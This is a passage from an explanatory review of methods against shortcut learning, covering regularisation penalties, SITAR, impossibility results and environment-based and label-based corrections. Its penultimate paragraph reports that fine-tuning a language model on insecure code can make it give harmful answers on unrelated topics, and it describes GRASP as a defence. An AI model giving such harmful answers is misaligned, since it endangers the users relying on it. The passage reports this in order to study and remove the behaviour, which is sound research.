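- **causal effect regularisation**, which penalises each squared weight in inverse proportion to an estimate of how much the feature really affects the label.

The synthetic data had two known concepts, two unknown concepts and one shortcut that became random at test time. When the shortcut was correlated only with the known concepts, every penalty removed it, because the unpenalised concepts already contained the same information. When it was also correlated with the unknown concepts, L1 moved the weight of both unknown concepts onto the shortcut, since one large weight can incur a smaller penalty than two smaller ones. L2 divided the weight between the shortcut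 and the unknown concepts. L1, L2 and EYE all made the model depend more on the shortcut than it did with no penalty.

This contradicts one of the paper's propositions, that L2 never increases the weight on a shortcut. The tomato example is a counterexample, because the background has a weight of zero without a penalty but 0.06 with uniform noise, which is equivalent to L2. L2 shrinks the weights as a group, but when features are correlated it can shift weight from the better feature to the worse one.

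Only causal effect regularisation succeeded throughout the synthetic tests. However, Hong and colleagues supplied it with a causal effect of 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which made its penalty on the shortcut 1,000 times stronger. This amounted to labelling the shortcut in advance. SITAR uses a penalty of the same form but must estimate the strengths from correlation, which is high for both shortcuts and good core features.

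On real text, the penalties shrank the core features too. In a version of MultiNLI where every contradiction in training contained a negation word, penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced reliance on negation but also hurt predictions on the test set. On a version of ColorMNIST, suitable strengths removed the shortcut, but this also required outside information, because the known concepts came from a network trained on digits with random colours. The penalties were less effective in neural networks than in linear models. With a hidden layer of ten units, they failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts.

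### Why the training data can't settle the question

Suppose two features, *A* and *B*, both match a binary label on every training example. A classifier could follow *A*, follow *B*, answer yes if either is present, or answer yes only if both are. All four rules have zero training error, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

SITAR's score of 70.3% with perfectly aligned colours is only an apparent exception, because it depends on which feature the experimenters wanted the classifier to use. A second team could use the same images and labels to train a classifier that tells red digits from green ones. For this team, colour would be the core feature and shape the shortcut. Since the training data are identical, SITAR would learn the same classifier. On test images where colour and the original label always disagree, a classifier that scores 70.3% by the first team's standard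 scores only 29.7% by the second team's. The score for plain training would rise from 0% to 100%.

Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, prove that the difficulty remains even when no feature predicts the label perfectly. In their construction, each of two features matches the label 90% of the time in training, independently of the other. In one world, the first feature stays 90% reliable, while the second's reliability can be anything from 0% to 100%. In another world, the roles are swapped. Two yes-or-no features allow only 16 classifiers, and the paper checks them all. The only one that beats chance everywhere in the first world copies the first feature, and it scores 0% in the second world when that feature's reliability falls to 0%. The training data look the same in both worlds, so every learning algorithm does no better than chance in some setting where a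 90% accurate classifier exists.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for all possible tasks, but a method can still work on many real tasks by relying on an assumption that usually holds for them. SITAR assumes that shortcuts are simple enough to show up as a strong correlation in a single dimension. This seems reasonable for tasks like recognising digits or animals, but not for judging ripeness.

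Other methods use different assumptions or more information. If the data come from several environments, knowing which environment each example belongs to can be enough to tell the core feature from the shortcut. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a small example with two environments. The core feature is wrong 20% of the time in both, while the shortcut is wrong 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other, so the core feature is the stable one. But if the environments are the same size and are mixed without labels, both features are wrong 20% of the time and nothing distinguishes them.

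Puli and colleagues instead use knowledge about the core feature. They damage it, for example by shuffling patches of an image so that the animal's shape is lost, and train a classifier on the result. Any accuracy above chance must come from something else, such as the background. A hypothesis-only classifier works the same way, since inference is impossible without the premise. They use such classifiers to reweight or adjust the training of a second model, which did better than a plainly trained model on Waterbirds, chest X-rays and inference data. One could also use these classifiers to aim noise, by scoring each dimension on its correlation with their predictions instead of with the label. In the tomato example, a classifier trained on greyscale photographs would direct the noise at the background rather than at colour.

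If people can label a shortcut, the penalty can target it directly. RR-ClArC finds the direction in a network's representation that corresponds to the labelled shortcut and penalises sensitivity along it, much as SITAR does for its high-correlation dimensions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared this and other corrections on small image datasets with very strong shortcuts. The most consistent method added altered copies of training images to break the correlation. They also found that labelling by hand is often infeasible, that an automatic labelling tool performed poorly when counterexamples were very rare, and that having so few counterexamples in the validation data made the choice of settings unreliable.

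*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for removing shortcuts from language models without labels. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, apparently because the examples share the persona of a malicious author. The paper assumes that this persona is more surprising to the pretrained model than the varied coding task, and so dominates the change in the weights. The method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once and finds the strongest direction of change in each adapted weight matrix. It then starts fine-tuning again and removes that direction from every update. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this eliminated the harmful answers and kept 98% of the improvement on the task.

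GRASP blocks new reliance on the suspected direction but leaves the model's existing use of it intact. SITAR penalises all sensitivity to a suspected dimension, including any that the task requires. If GRASP's assumption fails, the strongest direction may be one that the task requires. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the direction and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it. Müller and colleagues give their human judge the same role.
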